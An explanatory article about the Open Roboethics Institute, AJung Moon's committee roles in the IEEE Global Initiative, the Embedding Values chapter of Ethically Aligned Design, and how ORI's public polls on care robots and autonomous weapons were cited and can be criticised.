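# The Open Roboethics Institute and AJung Moon in the IEEE's AI ethics work

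## What are the Open Roboethics Institute and the IEEE Global Initiative?

The Open Roboethics Institute (ORI) is a small Canadian nonprofit that works on ethical and social questions about robots and artificial intelligence. In its early years it mostly polled the public on what robots should and should not do. The IEEE Global Initiative is a programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that has over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries and publishes technical standards. The Initiative wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long guidance document on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, and its members' proposals led to the 7000 series of IEEE standards projects.

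AJung Moon, a roboticist, connects the two organisations. Moon founded ORI, and later sat on the Global Initiative's executive committee and co-chaired one of its topic committees. This connection raises the question of how much a volunteer group that polled the public could shape the ethics work of a very large engineering body. Membership lists and published text settle some points, but others rest on what participants wrote about themselves, and in places the only evidence is a similarity between ORI's ideas and the IEEE's.

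### The Open Roboethics Institute

ORI began in 2012 at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where Moon was a graduate student in mechanical engineering. In a 2015 news release, UBC described ORI as an international think tank on roboethics (the ethics of designing and using robots), headquartered at the university and made up of expert volunteers from several disciplines and countries.

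Accounts of who founded the Open Roboethics Institute differ slightly. The institute's *About Us* page credits only Moon with founding it, and acknowledges Elizabeth Croft, Mike Van der Loos, Gianmarco Veruggio, Fiorella Operto and Jason Millar as founding members and advisors. Moon's biography in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) describes Moon as a "co-founder". Both can be true if Moon started the project and the others joined at the outset.

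Besides Moon, three ORI members are most relevant to the IEEE's AI ethics work. Van der Loos is a UBC mechanical engineer who directed a rehabilitation robotics laboratory and helped run the university's human-robot interaction group. Millar taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa. Shalaleh Rismani, already an ORI spokesperson in 2015, is now its executive director. The *Shalaleh Rismani* page of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University in Montreal whose interests include AI ethics, risk analysis and safety engineering.

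Moon's research explains much of ORI's starting point. Her doctorate at UBC dealt with the nonverbal behaviour, such as hand gestures and gaze, that a robot can use when working alongside a person. Among other problems, she studied what a robot should do when it and a human reach for the same object at the same time. An engineer can make the robot hesitate, yield or carry on, and can measure how people react to each, but whether the robot *ought* to yield is a different kind of question. Her 2012 master's thesis had "What should a robot do?" in its title, and ORI adopted the question as a sort of motto.

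ORI's answer was that designers should not settle the matter by themselves. According to Moon's ORI profile, the group aims to find ways for the stakeholders of robotics to influence, together, how robots shape the future. Stakeholders here are anyone who makes robots, uses them or has to live with their effects. The profile also includes a second question, "What decisions are we comfortable delegating to robots?", which ORI had pursued for self-driving vehicles, care robots and lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that decide to use lethal force without human intervention). ORI relied mainly on polls and also tried to bring the results to policymakers. It reported at the time that Moon delivered a statement to a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva on 13 November 2015.

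The group was then called the Open Roboethics initiative, or ORi, and the IEEE still used that name in December 2016. ORI incorporated as a nonprofit in 2017, with Moon, Millar and Rismani as directors. Moon's profile, written during a leave of absence that ended in June 2019, already uses "Institute". The name most probably changed when the group incorporated, though ORI's history does not give a date for the change.

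Incorporation also changed what ORI did. According to its history, ORI ran its main series of polls between 2012 and 2016, so it had most of its results when the IEEE programme was getting under way. It continued some survey work, studying public attitudes to semi-autonomous cars with the Korea Transport Institute from 2017, but turned towards research and consulting. Its founders also set up a separate consultancy, Generation R, with Moon as chief executive. The consulting led to a free toolkit, Foresight into AI Ethics (2019), which gives teams a step-by-step method for drawing up an ethics strategy for their own AI projects. Starting in 2021, ORI set up reading and discussion groups for students at three Canadian universities. It now describes itself on its home page as a "community builder and resource creator".

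A new team took over the directorship in 2022, and Moon moved to an advisory role. By then she had been senior advisor to the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation and had joined McGill. According to Mila's *AJung Moon* page, she is an associate professor at McGill and directs the Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) lab, which studies the social and ethical implications of robots and AI systems.

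ORI is still active on a modest scale. In 2024 and 2025 it held two roundtables on how robots change workers' lives, described in its *Reflecting on Worker Impact at the CRC Robotics Symposium*. The discussions fed into a brief for the Canadian government's consultation on AI. In that brief, *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, Rismani, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue that firms usually consult their workers too late, after choosing a system, and that both trust and productivity suffer as a result. They propose "automation stewards", workers trained to represent their colleagues from the moment a firm starts considering robots. The proposal applies ORI's earlier idea to employees instead of the general public.

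The Open Roboethics Institute's (ORI) *Community Roundtable* notice announced an evening meeting in Montreal on 25 February 2026, where people without any technical background could prepare submissions to a public consultation on AI. ORI's latest dated activity is from 17 April 2026. The programme of the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo RoboHub Spring Symposium (2026)* lists ORI for a short talk, and ORI's *Waterloo RoboHub Symposium* (2026) page advertises a workshop at the same event on how to include the Canadian public in decisions about robotics.

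### The IEEE Global Initiative

The Global Initiative started in April 2016, four years after ORI. In a background note, the IEEE says the programme aims to move the debate about autonomous machines beyond both "paranoia" and "uncritical admiration", and to show that attention to ethical values can help innovation. According to the note, the programme's two main outputs are *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposals for new standards.

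In December 2016, the initiative was called the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. By December 2017, its name was the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, but the programme and its leadership continued.

Raja Chatila, a French roboticist who had just finished a term as president of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, chaired the Initiative. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister, was vice-chair. The executive director was John C. Havens, a writer on technology and wellbeing with a background in public relations. Havens knew of ORI and Moon's work a year before the Initiative launched. In April 2015, an article he wrote for the news site Mashable about whether robots should kill on their own linked to Moon's ORI profile, according to that page's log of incoming links. The link does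 not establish how Moon came to join the Initiative.

At the end of 2016 the executive committee had fifteen members. They included academics in robotics and computer science, officers of various IEEE bodies, and people from companies such as Cisco, EMC and NXP and from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Moon, then a doctoral candidate, was listed as co-founder of ORI.

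Below the executive committee, topic committees did the writing. There were eight in the first round:

- general principles
- embedding values into autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- the safety of highly capable future AI
- personal data
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
- law

Each committee wrote one section of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and people could belong to more than one committee. The sections consist of "issues", each with one or more "candidate recommendations". For instance, the general principles committee asked how to ensure that AI systems do not infringe human rights. It gave background, recommended that society set up governance frameworks to oversee safety assurance and the investigation of accidents, and listed human rights treaties for further reading.

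The Initiative was part of Industry Connections, a programme of the IEEE Standards Association, which runs the IEEE's standards projects. Industry Connections lets organisations and individuals develop their ideas about a new technology before anyone is ready to standardise it. Some of this work leads to standards, a process the IEEE calls "incubating".

ORI and the Initiative shared some vocabulary but did not always use the same word to mean the same thing. In 2016, the Initiative's mission was to ensure that every "technologist" had the education, training and power to put ethical considerations first. By the end of 2017, the Initiative had replaced "technologist" with "every stakeholder involved in the design and development" of these systems. *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!*, the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's notice for the 2019 edition, defines a stakeholder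 as anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or "messaging" around these systems, which is almost word for word the 2016 definition of a technologist. Although the newer term seems closer to ORI's language, this definition excludes people who merely meet a robot in a hospital corridor, whose opinions ORI's polls sought. The mission statement was only one part of the Initiative's output, and its committees did discuss users and affected communities.

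### The three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*

Version 1 came out on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public discussion. Over one hundred people had worked on it, and its eight sections contained more than eighty issues and candidate recommendations. The IEEE asked for comments by 6 March 2017 and received over two hundred pages of them. The contributors acknowledged as a weakness that most of them lived in North America or Europe, although they came from all but one continent.

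Version 2 followed in December 2017. It revised the eight original sections and added five new ones, bringing the total to more than 120 issues and candidate recommendations. By then the Initiative had grown to over 250 people, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

The First Edition, published in 2019, was the third version but the first that the IEEE did not present as a draft. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society said the Initiative had brought together more than a thousand participants from six continents, and that the wider community around it numbered over 2,000.

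These figures show growth, but they don't all count the same thing. The hundred people counted in 2016 created the document. The later totals count the Initiative's members or participants, who may not have written any of it, so it is hard to tell from the size of the group how much one person contributed to the text.

### Why the guidance is not a standard

Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* describes itself as "a working reference tool". Although the IEEE is famous for its standards, a notice in Version 1 states that "this document is NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". The disclaimers add that it is not a code of conduct, a professional code of ethics, a position or policy statement, or a formal report. The IEEE released it under a Creative Commons licence so that any organisation could adopt parts of it at its own discretion.

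The recommendations were also provisional. The Initiative chose the word "candidate" to avoid implying that they were final, and it warned that committee members might not yet agree on the content of their own section. A name in a committee list showed only that the person belonged to that committee. Contributors wrote as individuals, without committing their universities or employers, and the preferred citation gives the Initiative as a whole as the author. Moon's place in the lists is firm evidence that she took part, but it does not show which sentences she wrote, and it did not make ORI as an organisation a party to the text.

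Developing a standard is a more formal process. The IEEE Standards Association must first approve a project, which then receives a number beginning with "P". Volunteers in a working group draft the text, and the IEEE publishes it as a standard only after a vote. A standard normally contains requirements or defined procedures, so a company can claim to conform and others can check the claim. For example, P7002, a project on data privacy, set out to define requirements for how companies collect personal data. A company cannot conform in the same way to a recommendation that society should establish governance frameworks.

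The IEEE expected some of Version 1's content to go into formal standards development, and the Initiative encouraged its members to propose standards projects based on their committee work. Three projects had approval in December 2016, and eleven, P7000 to P7010, had it a year later. But guidance could enter a standard through this process only if somebody proposed a project and a working group, whose members had not necessarily sat on the original committee, decided to include it.

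## What did AJung Moon and other ORI members do in the Global Initiative?

When the Global Initiative published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, Moon sat on its executive committee and co-chaired its committee on Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems. That committee wrote about how engineers can make machines respect the norms of the people around them, meaning a community's shared expectations about how its members should behave. Two of her ORI colleagues, Mike Van der Loos and Jason Millar, belonged to topic committees. A year later Moon no longer co-chaired the Embedding Values committee, but she was still on the executive committee when the First Edition came out in 2019.

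### Committee posts

When the IEEE Standards Association announced the Initiative in April 2016, it said the executive committee would give strategic guidance for the whole programme, while other committees would propose standards projects and draft language for codes of conduct. Moon's work as a co-chair therefore brought her closer to the drafting than her seat on the executive committee did.

According to the IEEE's lists of 13 December 2016, the Embedding Values committee had 25 members. The other co-chair was Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova on leave at IBM. Raja Chatila, the chair of the whole Initiative, was a member, as were the roboticist Alan Winfield, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Van der Loos was an ordinary member.

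Millar sat on the committee on methodologies for ethical research and design, which looked at how engineers learn about ethics and how companies deal with it. The committee objected that engineering degrees seldom required any ethics, and it listed the need to include stakeholders as one of its issues. ORI had argued for including stakeholders for years, but so had many others, and Millar was one of more than a dozen members.

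The lists show Moon under ORI's name but give only university posts for Van der Loos and Millar. Although both men were founding members of ORI, they seem to have joined the Initiative as academics.

Moon describes herself as the "founder and Co-Chair" of the Embedding Values committee. The IEEE lists her as a co-chair but does not name the committee's founder, so her claim to have founded it rests on her own word. The IEEE does list John Havens and Eva Schulz-Kamm as "Founding Committee Co-Chair" of committees that each had stopped chairing by December 2016. The label probably marked co-chairs who had handed over to someone else, in which case its absence beside Moon's name does not count against her claim.

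By December 2017 the chairs had changed. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 lists them as Rossi and Bertram Malle, a professor of cognitive, linguistic and psychological sciences at Brown University who had been an ordinary member the year before. It gives no reason for the change. Rossi and Malle were still the chairs in the First Edition. Moon attaches her two titles to the December 2017 text, but "Co-Chair" most likely refers to her earlier term.

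Moon is listed as a member of the executive committee in 2016, 2017 and 2019. The committee had fifteen members in the first of those years and seventeen in the other two, and only ten people, including Moon, were on all three lists. The acknowledgements in the later versions name executive members and committee chairs but not ordinary members, so they do not show how long Van der Loos and Millar stayed.

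In version 2, the IEEE thanked thirty organisations, including ORI, for research and insights that had raised awareness of ethical issues in autonomous systems. It had not named ORI in the equivalent list a year earlier. The IEEE was thanking these organisations, which also included the World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics, for their work in the field generally, so the list is no evidence that ORI as an organisation drafted anything.

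The executive committee agreed in 2023 on a renewed form of the Initiative, which continues today under the IEEE's name for it, the Global Initiative 2.0. Moon was on the 2019 committee, but that does not mean she took part in the 2023 decision or has a post in the new programme.

### Identifying a community's norms

The committee's 2016 chapter sets out three steps for designers. They should identify the norms of the community that a system will enter, build those norms into the system, and evaluate whether the system's norms fit those of the people in the community. The committee expected designers to repeat the steps, because the right norms depend on the system, its purpose and its users.

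Social and moral norms are harder to identify than written laws because people express them through behaviour, language, customs, symbols and objects. Norms also differ between communities, from single families to whole nations. Even within one community, different norms matter for a self-driving car and a hospital robot. For these reasons, the committee called a universal set of norms for all autonomous systems "not realistic". It recommended that researchers from several disciplines study and document the norms of particular communities for particular tasks, and make the results available to designers.

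The committee's argument was more about feasibility than moral philosophy. It claimed that a designer who wants to know how a machine should behave in a given place has to find out what people there expect, but it did not deny that some moral truths hold everywhere. People's expectations may conflict, and the committee dealt with that problem separately, under the heading of moral overload, where it referred readers to ORI's polls.

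A community's norms may be unjust, so a robot that learned to treat people as the community does could learn to discriminate. The 2016 chapter has no general rule for this case, but its discussion of bias covers part of it.

### Bias and vulnerable people

The committee traced built-in bias to several parts of a system. Bias can start with the sensors, if a robot's detection method relies on every person having two arms and misses someone who has one. It can also arise in how the system processes what it senses and responds to people of different ethnicities or genders, and the system's appearance can reinforce stereotypes. The committee gave the example of a face recognition system trained entirely on Caucasian faces, which may work badly or not at all for other people. Users would experience such a system as discriminatory even if its designer did not intend it.

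The committee argued that bias matters more in a robot because people tend to go along with robots' requests. It cited a 2016 paper by Robinette and colleagues on people trusting robots too much in emergency evacuations, and warned that someone could use such systems to manipulate others.

The term "vulnerable population" traditionally covers groups such as children, older adults, prisoners, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. The committee also widened it to include people whose setting makes them vulnerable. A healthy adult riding in a self-driving car depends on the car's decisions and can do little about them. Even a strong factory worker is at a physical disadvantage next to a 400-pound robot with powerful motors. On this view, vulnerability depends partly on the relation between a person and a machine, so designers cannot identify everyone at risk from a list of social groups.

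If the wider definition counts every passenger and every machine operator as vulnerable, the word no longer identifies the people who most need protection. The committee partly addressed this problem in its recommendations on trust, where it expected more vulnerable categories of users to require more stringent criteria, but it did not explain how to rank the categories.

The committee's main remedy was for designers to involve members of the affected groups in the whole engineering process, from design to testing and marketing, and to work with behavioural scientists, advocacy groups and regulators. It acknowledged that no single voice represents all vulnerable people, and that researchers did not yet know how far built-in biases change the way people interact with robots or how they affect users over long periods.

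### Building norms into a system

Only one of the chapter's seven issues deals with the second step, how to build norms into a computer. Three deal with identifying norms and three with evaluation.

Under that issue the committee described two approaches. In a top-down approach, engineers give the system rules or principles, and the system uses them to judge possible actions. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns about human values from experience, somewhat as a child learns which behaviour is safe and acceptable. The committee noted that this comparison is limited because a child can feel pain and empathise with others, and AI systems could not imitate these abilities. It expected engineers to simulate them or find substitutes.

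The recommendation begins "Research on this front should be encouraged" and contains no method that an engineer could apply. The committee was probably right not to promise one in 2016, but a team that had carefully documented a community's norms would find little in the chapter about what to do with them.

### Evaluating the result

For the third step, the committee considered testing whether the machine behaves as people expect each other to behave. It rejected this test because people do not expect the same things of machines and humans. For instance, they have norms about how a person should express emotion, which make little sense for a machine without emotions. They may also expect a machine to destroy itself if that would prevent harm to a human, which they would not normally demand of a person. The committee concluded that the two sets of norms should be compatible but need not be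 identical.

This makes evaluation harder, since a designer cannot simply copy human norms and check that the system matches them. Researchers have to ask people separately what they expect of one another and what they expect of the machine, and record where the answers differ. The committee also wanted other measures, including whether people approve of the system, trust it and benefit from its presence. It recommended tests both before release and throughout a system's life. Early tests would best take place in controlled settings where members of the community could try the system safely. The committee's example was Japan's *Tokku* zones, special areas for testing robots.

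The committee wanted people to have the correct level of trust in a system, which is not always a higher level. People will not use a system they distrust, but they may come to harm if they trust it beyond its abilities. A robot working with people should therefore communicate what it is about to do and why. The committee thought written disclaimers were inadequate for this purpose. It suggested that a system notify its user whenever its confidence in a solution changes significantly, and that designers prevent people from operating it outside known safe conditions.

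Outsiders such as regulators and accident investigators need different information. For them the committee proposed a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would log a system's changes and behaviour. It acknowledged that a log can help investigators trace a fault but does not make a machine-learning system fully transparent. It also recommended that regulators work with users and developers to define a minimum level of value alignment that a third party could check before deployment. No agreed method for such a check existed at the time.

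### What changed by 2019

The committee's subject, embedding values, appeared in all three versions. Its chapter grew from 14 pages to 29, though the page layout also changed. The IEEE left the chapters on autonomous weapons, highly capable AI and extended reality out of the First Edition, citing timing.

The basic approach remained the same, and in its 2019 summary the IEEE still told designers to start with the norms of the specific community and task. Some of the language became more cautious about machines. The committee called machines entering human communities "autonomous agents" in 2016 and "quasi-autonomous agents" by 2017. The chapter's name also changed, from "Autonomous Intelligent Systems" to "Autonomous and Intelligent Systems".

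A more substantial revision concerns the limits on local norms. The web page *A/IS culture and context* reproduces a later wording of the argument against universal norms. This passage most probably comes from the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, because it refers to another "chapter", that edition's word for what the drafts called sections. It keeps the 2016 conclusion that one set of norms for every system is unrealistic, and adds two qualifications.

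The first is that designers should look for norms that people in a community broadly observe, rather than go to the other extreme and tailor a system completely to each individual's preferences. The second is that universal human rights must limit which norms designers build into a system. The rights alone are too general to specify how a machine should behave in a particular community. A right to privacy, for example, does not settle whether a care robot should knock before it enters a bedroom. But a designer could appeal to the rights to refuse a local norm that discriminates against some of the people the robot serves.

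This answers much of the objection about unjust communities. Version 1 also included human rights, but in the general principles committee's section. The later wording connects them directly to the choice of norms. It still leaves hard cases where people disagree about what a right requires.

The process also changed between the drafts and the First Edition. In December 2017 the IEEE planned for the committees to vote on every candidate recommendation before the final version. It also reported complaints that version 1 was too "Western", a serious criticism for a chapter about the norms of different communities. Moon stopped co-chairing the committee before the work on the final version, so her role in the 2016 text is better documented than any role she had in the 2019 wording.

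### How much of the text was Moon's?

Nobody signed the chapter or its individual passages, and belonging to the committee did not imply agreement with them. A few details suggest that several people wrote the 2016 text. For instance, the committee explained why it preferred "compatibility" to "alignment", then used "value alignment" as another name for compatibility in the next recommendation. The membership list also has "How to Imbue" in curly brackets after the name of Nell Watson, a member from Singularity University, which looks like an editor's note left in by mistake. "Imbuing" was the committee's word for putting values into machines, so the note may mean that members divided the work by topic.

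The committee's suggested reading includes ORI's polls, Wallach's book *Moral Machines* (written with Colin Allen), several pieces by Winfield, and work on robots in mental health care by Laurel Riek, another member. Wallach, Winfield and Riek may each have supplied the passage that cites their work, but a colleague on the committee could equally have recommended their publications.

One passage on trust is close to Moon's doctoral research on robots' nonverbal behaviour. According to the passage, people naturally use verbal and nonverbal behaviour to show others what to expect, while a robot does so only if its designers make it. Moon is a plausible source, but so are the committee's other specialists in human-robot interaction, including Riek and Vanessa Evers of the University of Twente.

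According to her biography in version 1, Moon believes that deciding what a robot should do "can be a highly creative process" in which designers actively discuss the question with other stakeholder groups. The committee's advice to involve stakeholders throughout the engineering process closely matches that belief, but the committee cited the disability rights movement for it, particularly James Charlton's book *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2000), which was published twelve years before ORI began.

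## How were ORI's surveys used in Ethically Aligned Design?

The Embedding Values committee listed ORI's polls as further reading on moral overload, the problem a designer faces when a system is subject to several values that it cannot satisfy all at once. The committee did not report any of the polls' results, and there is no sign that those results determined its recommendations. ORI had also surveyed about a thousand people on autonomous weapons a year earlier, but the chapter on that subject does not cite the survey.

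### The advice on conflicting values

In version 1 of the IEEE's guidance, the committee noted that designers must consider legal requirements, commercial interests, and social and moral values, and asked which should come first. It recommended "the shared set of values of the larger stakeholder groups". A self-driving car, for instance, should rank the factors in its decisions as its target users would, even if the designer, manufacturer or client would rank them differently. Where stakeholder groups disagree, the committee suggested using the Common Good Principle, which it took from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

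The committee also wanted designers to state their reasons for their ranking, so that a third party could follow them. It accepted that the right ranking might differ between contexts, or change over time within the same system. A system could keep up with such changes by asking its users directly or learning from their responses.

The reading list for this passage consists of the Markkula Center's text on the common good, a 2012 paper by Jeroen van den Hoven on moral overload in engineering, and ORI's series of polls. The committee described the polls as one of the sources that document differences in people's moral decisions and changes in how they rank values, and it singled out those on care robots.

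The polls support this modest claim, since they can show that people rank values differently and that the ranking changes with the circumstances. They cannot settle whether designers ought to follow the larger groups, because that is a moral question about what to do with people's opinions.

The Open Roboethics Institute's *Results* page for the care-robot poll credits the analysis to Joost Hilte, with help from Moon, Van der Loos, Rismani and others. Moon and Van der Loos both sat on the committee, so in citing the poll it was recommending work that two of its own members had helped produce.

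The First Edition, published in 2019 after Moon's term as co-chair had ended, still lists ORI's polls with much the same description, although they are now one of 17 items.

### Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?

ORI worked with Robohub, a robotics news site, to run the poll that the committee singled out. According to Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the poll drew 325 responses to two fictional cases.

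Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic whose poor health prevents her from fetching things or cooking, so a care robot does these tasks for her. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor wants him on a healthy diet, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food. In both cases the robot can protect the patient's health or respect the patient's autonomy, but it can't fully do both.

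ORI asked what the robot should do if the patient owned it and if someone else did, such as a hospital or a relative. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time when the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so when someone else did. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if it had another owner.

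ORI then asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, and respondents split evenly. This makes the poll hard to use to guide design. A designer who followed the poll's answers about Emma and Jack would make ownership matter a great deal, but one who followed its answers to the direct question would find no majority for doing so.

A rule based on the first set would also have the unpleasant consequence that patients who could afford to buy a robot would get to decide what they eat and drink, while patients with a hospital's robot would have to follow the doctor's orders. Respondents may not have had this in mind when they answered. Some probably thought of ownership simply as a right to use one's property as one likes, a view several expressed in their comments.

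ORI received hundreds of comments, which may be more useful to a designer than the percentages. ORI sorted the respondents into those who put personal autonomy first, those who put the patient's welfare or the benefit to society first, and those who looked for a compromise. One person in the last group suggested a robot that refuses once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obeys. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together. This would let Emma help set the rule before she next asks for a drink.

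ORI's members acknowledged gaps in its other care-robot polls. Bassani noted in *Robot caregivers* that a question about how much older people should interact with robots had ignored their cognitive abilities. Emma's case has the same gap, since ORI did not say whether she could make decisions for herself. In *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants*, Rismani and Moon concluded that people could accept autonomous bathing robots if they felt safe and in control, but added that ideas of privacy vary between cultures.

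### Asking for reasons as well as votes

ORI's interest in the reasons behind people's opinions goes back to a study that Moon and Van der Loos carried out with the ethicist Peter Danielson before ORI began. *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) explains that conventional surveys show what people think of robots but reveal little about why. If people choose from a list of reasons supplied by experts, the experts' selection can influence the answers.

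The researchers used N-Reasons, an online platform from UBC's Centre for Applied Ethics. Participants read a short description of a robot, answered a question with yes, no or neutral, and had to give a reason. They could write their own or vote for an earlier participant's. As more people took part, fewer wrote new reasons, until nearly everyone was voting for existing ones. The researchers took this as a sign that they had collected enough reasons. Three coders with backgrounds in philosophy, English and engineering then grouped the reasons by their main ideas.

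The survey had nine questions. The paper analyses three of them, two about the Predator, an American military drone, and one about a Japanese robot that helps to bathe older people:

| Question | Participants | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should remote-controlled Predators carry lethal weapons in combat? | 300 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| Should anyone develop fully autonomous, lethally armed Predators? | 299 | 9% | 81% | 10% |
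| Should robots replace humans for some tasks in the physical care of the old? | 298 | 66% | 7% | 26% |

Of those who rejected autonomous Predators, 32% were worried about who would be responsible for mistakes, 28% doubted that the machines would work well enough, and 25% said that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Better engineering might satisfy people who doubt the technology, but it would not satisfy those who object on principle.

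Participants were shown earlier answers, so the first people to respond could have influenced everyone else. The researchers had divided participants into an expert group, a lay group, and a mixed group in which lay people joined after the experts. The most popular reasons appeared in all three groups, which suggests that lay people did not simply copy them from experts. Early answers could still have influenced later ones within each group.

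ORI later used the public's answers to determine the behaviour of an elevator-riding robot. A robot waiting at an elevator has to do something even when the public is divided, so somebody has to decide how to turn divided answers into a rule, a choice that isn't needed to report a poll. The project addressed how to build a community's norms into a machine, the part of the problem on which the Embedding Values committee had least to offer.

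### The 2015 survey on autonomous weapons

In its international survey on lethal autonomous weapons, ORI asked each participant to choose the main reason for these weapons and the main reason against them. ORI took the options from the most common answers in the earlier study. It published the results in November 2015 as *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

At that point 1,002 people had responded, and at least 915 had answered all six main questions. Volunteers had produced versions in 14 languages, counting English and two forms of written Chinese. The largest groups came from the United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and the United Kingdom (50), and the rest from 49 other countries. The average age was 34, and 11% of those who completed the survey had served in the military.

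ORI compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones, for which a person elsewhere makes the decision to use lethal force. Its main findings were:

- 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones in a war.
- 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons.
- 67% said that all types of autonomous weapons should be banned internationally.
- 56% said that autonomous weapons should not be developed or used.
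- 85% said that they should not be used for offensive purposes.

The 67% comes from a question that supposed an international ban on certain types of autonomous weapons and asked which types people felt most strongly should be included. Participants could choose "none", but ORI called the question an "implicit measure" of general support or rejection. The 56% comes from a direct question and is the safer measure of outright opposition. The 85% includes this 56%, along with people who would allow the weapons only for defence and people who would develop them but never use them.

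ORI had a legal argument for asking the public. Under the Martens Clause, which appears in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, humane principles and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases that existing law does not cover. Lawyers disagree about how to apply the clause, but ORI argued that public engagement was one way to meet its requirements. No comparable clause supports polling on care robots, so following public opinion about them needs another justification.

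The weapons chapter in version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* does not cite the survey or include it in its lists of further resources. No ORI member belonged to the committee that wrote the chapter. Moon led the survey's design, Millar led its analysis, and Van der Loos was one of its supervisors, but all three served on other committees of the Initiative.

The chapter calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", which most of ORI's respondents would probably have welcomed. The phrase was already common in United Nations discussions, and many organisations were arguing for such control at the time. The chapter cites several of them, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Future of Life Institute. Its agreement with ORI's respondents is therefore only a similarity of views. The First Edition has no weapons chapter, so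 a citation could not have been added there later.

### Who answered the polls?

People chose whether to take part in ORI's polls. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot* invited readers to vote on the page. Readers of a robotics site probably know more about robots than most people, and may like them better. Few are likely to be in Emma's or Jack's position. For the weapons survey, ORI and its volunteers shared an open link, which anyone interested in the subject could pass on. ORI called the survey "systematic", but its sample cannot be used to estimate what the world's population thinks, or even what Canadians think.

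ORI had partial replies to this. It acknowledged that some countries were under-represented and kept the weapons survey open indefinitely, hoping to reach more of their people. More responses might make the sample more varied, but respondents would still be selecting themselves. In the N-Reasons study, the researchers assigned volunteers to groups at random. Moon and colleagues argued that this gave their experiments validity even with self-selected participants. Random assignment does support comparisons between the groups, but it does not make the volunteers representative of the public.

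The committee's purpose for the polls did not require a representative sample. A few hundred volunteers are enough to show that people disagree about care robots and that ownership changes many of their answers, but not to identify the values of "the larger stakeholder groups", which a designer would need to know to follow the committee's advice.

### How much depends on the wording?

ORI members Millar and Moon published some of the most detailed criticism of polls like ORI's in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). They distinguish questions about a technology from questions about one of its applications. When asked whether their government should use autonomous weapons to guard against terrorism, people may answer based on how they feel about terrorism. Millar and Moon note that people could answer the same question about "phased cyclotrons",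 an unfamiliar device, without knowing what they were.

Millar and Moon's main example is a 2012 poll by the Washington Post and ABC News on drone strikes against terrorist suspects. The newspaper reported that the American public loved drones, but Millar and Moon thought the results showed only that the public loved eliminating terrorist suspects abroad.

Emotion can add to the problem. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment in an unrelated negligence case than people who had watched abstract figures. Millar and Moon suspected that words such as "terrorist" in a poll could similarly make people favour whatever weapon the question offers. They also warned against describing robots in human roles, such as guardian, protector or decision-maker, because people might then respond to the machine as if it were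 a person.

The criticism also applies to Moon's own N-Reasons study. The question about remote-controlled Predators always came before the one about autonomous Predators, and it described the remote-controlled drone as able to do reconnaissance "without endangering human pilots". Support fell from 35% for the remote-controlled drones to 9% for the autonomous ones, but the order and wording may account for part of the fall.

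The 2015 survey did better by these standards. ORI defined both kinds of weapon in the questions, did not mention terrorists, and randomised the order of the first two questions. However, it defined an autonomous weapon as a system that "makes the decision to use lethal force", which describes the machine as a decision-maker. Such a weapon is hard to describe briefly in any other way, and nobody knows whether the phrase affected the results. In a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, the choice between "lethal robots" and "robotic weapons" had no effect. Millar and Moon accepted that researchers still had to find out how much these biases matter in practice.

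The objection to application-specific questions is weaker for care robots, because their designers need to know what people think about particular situations like Emma's. Someone deciding whether to ban a whole class of weapons needs to know what people think of the technology in general. But Millar and Moon noted that people may answer two similar questions differently just because they are asked both. That could have exaggerated the effect of ownership in the care-robot poll, and might help explain why answers to the direct question were evenly split.

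### Should the majority decide?

Even a perfect poll would not settle what the designer ought to do. A majority can be wrong, and the people who bear the consequences of a decision may be a small minority of those who vote on it. In its example of the self-driving car, the committee told designers to follow the car's target users, but pedestrians are stakeholders too. Robohub recalled that in an earlier ORI poll about unavoidable fatal accidents, people who wanted the car to protect its passengers gave reasons such as "I bought the car. It should protect me." If designers followed the buyers, pedestrians would bear more of the risk without having had a say.

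In the same chapter, the committee asked designers to pay special attention to vulnerable people, but it did not explain what to do when the larger groups' values conflict with those people's interests.

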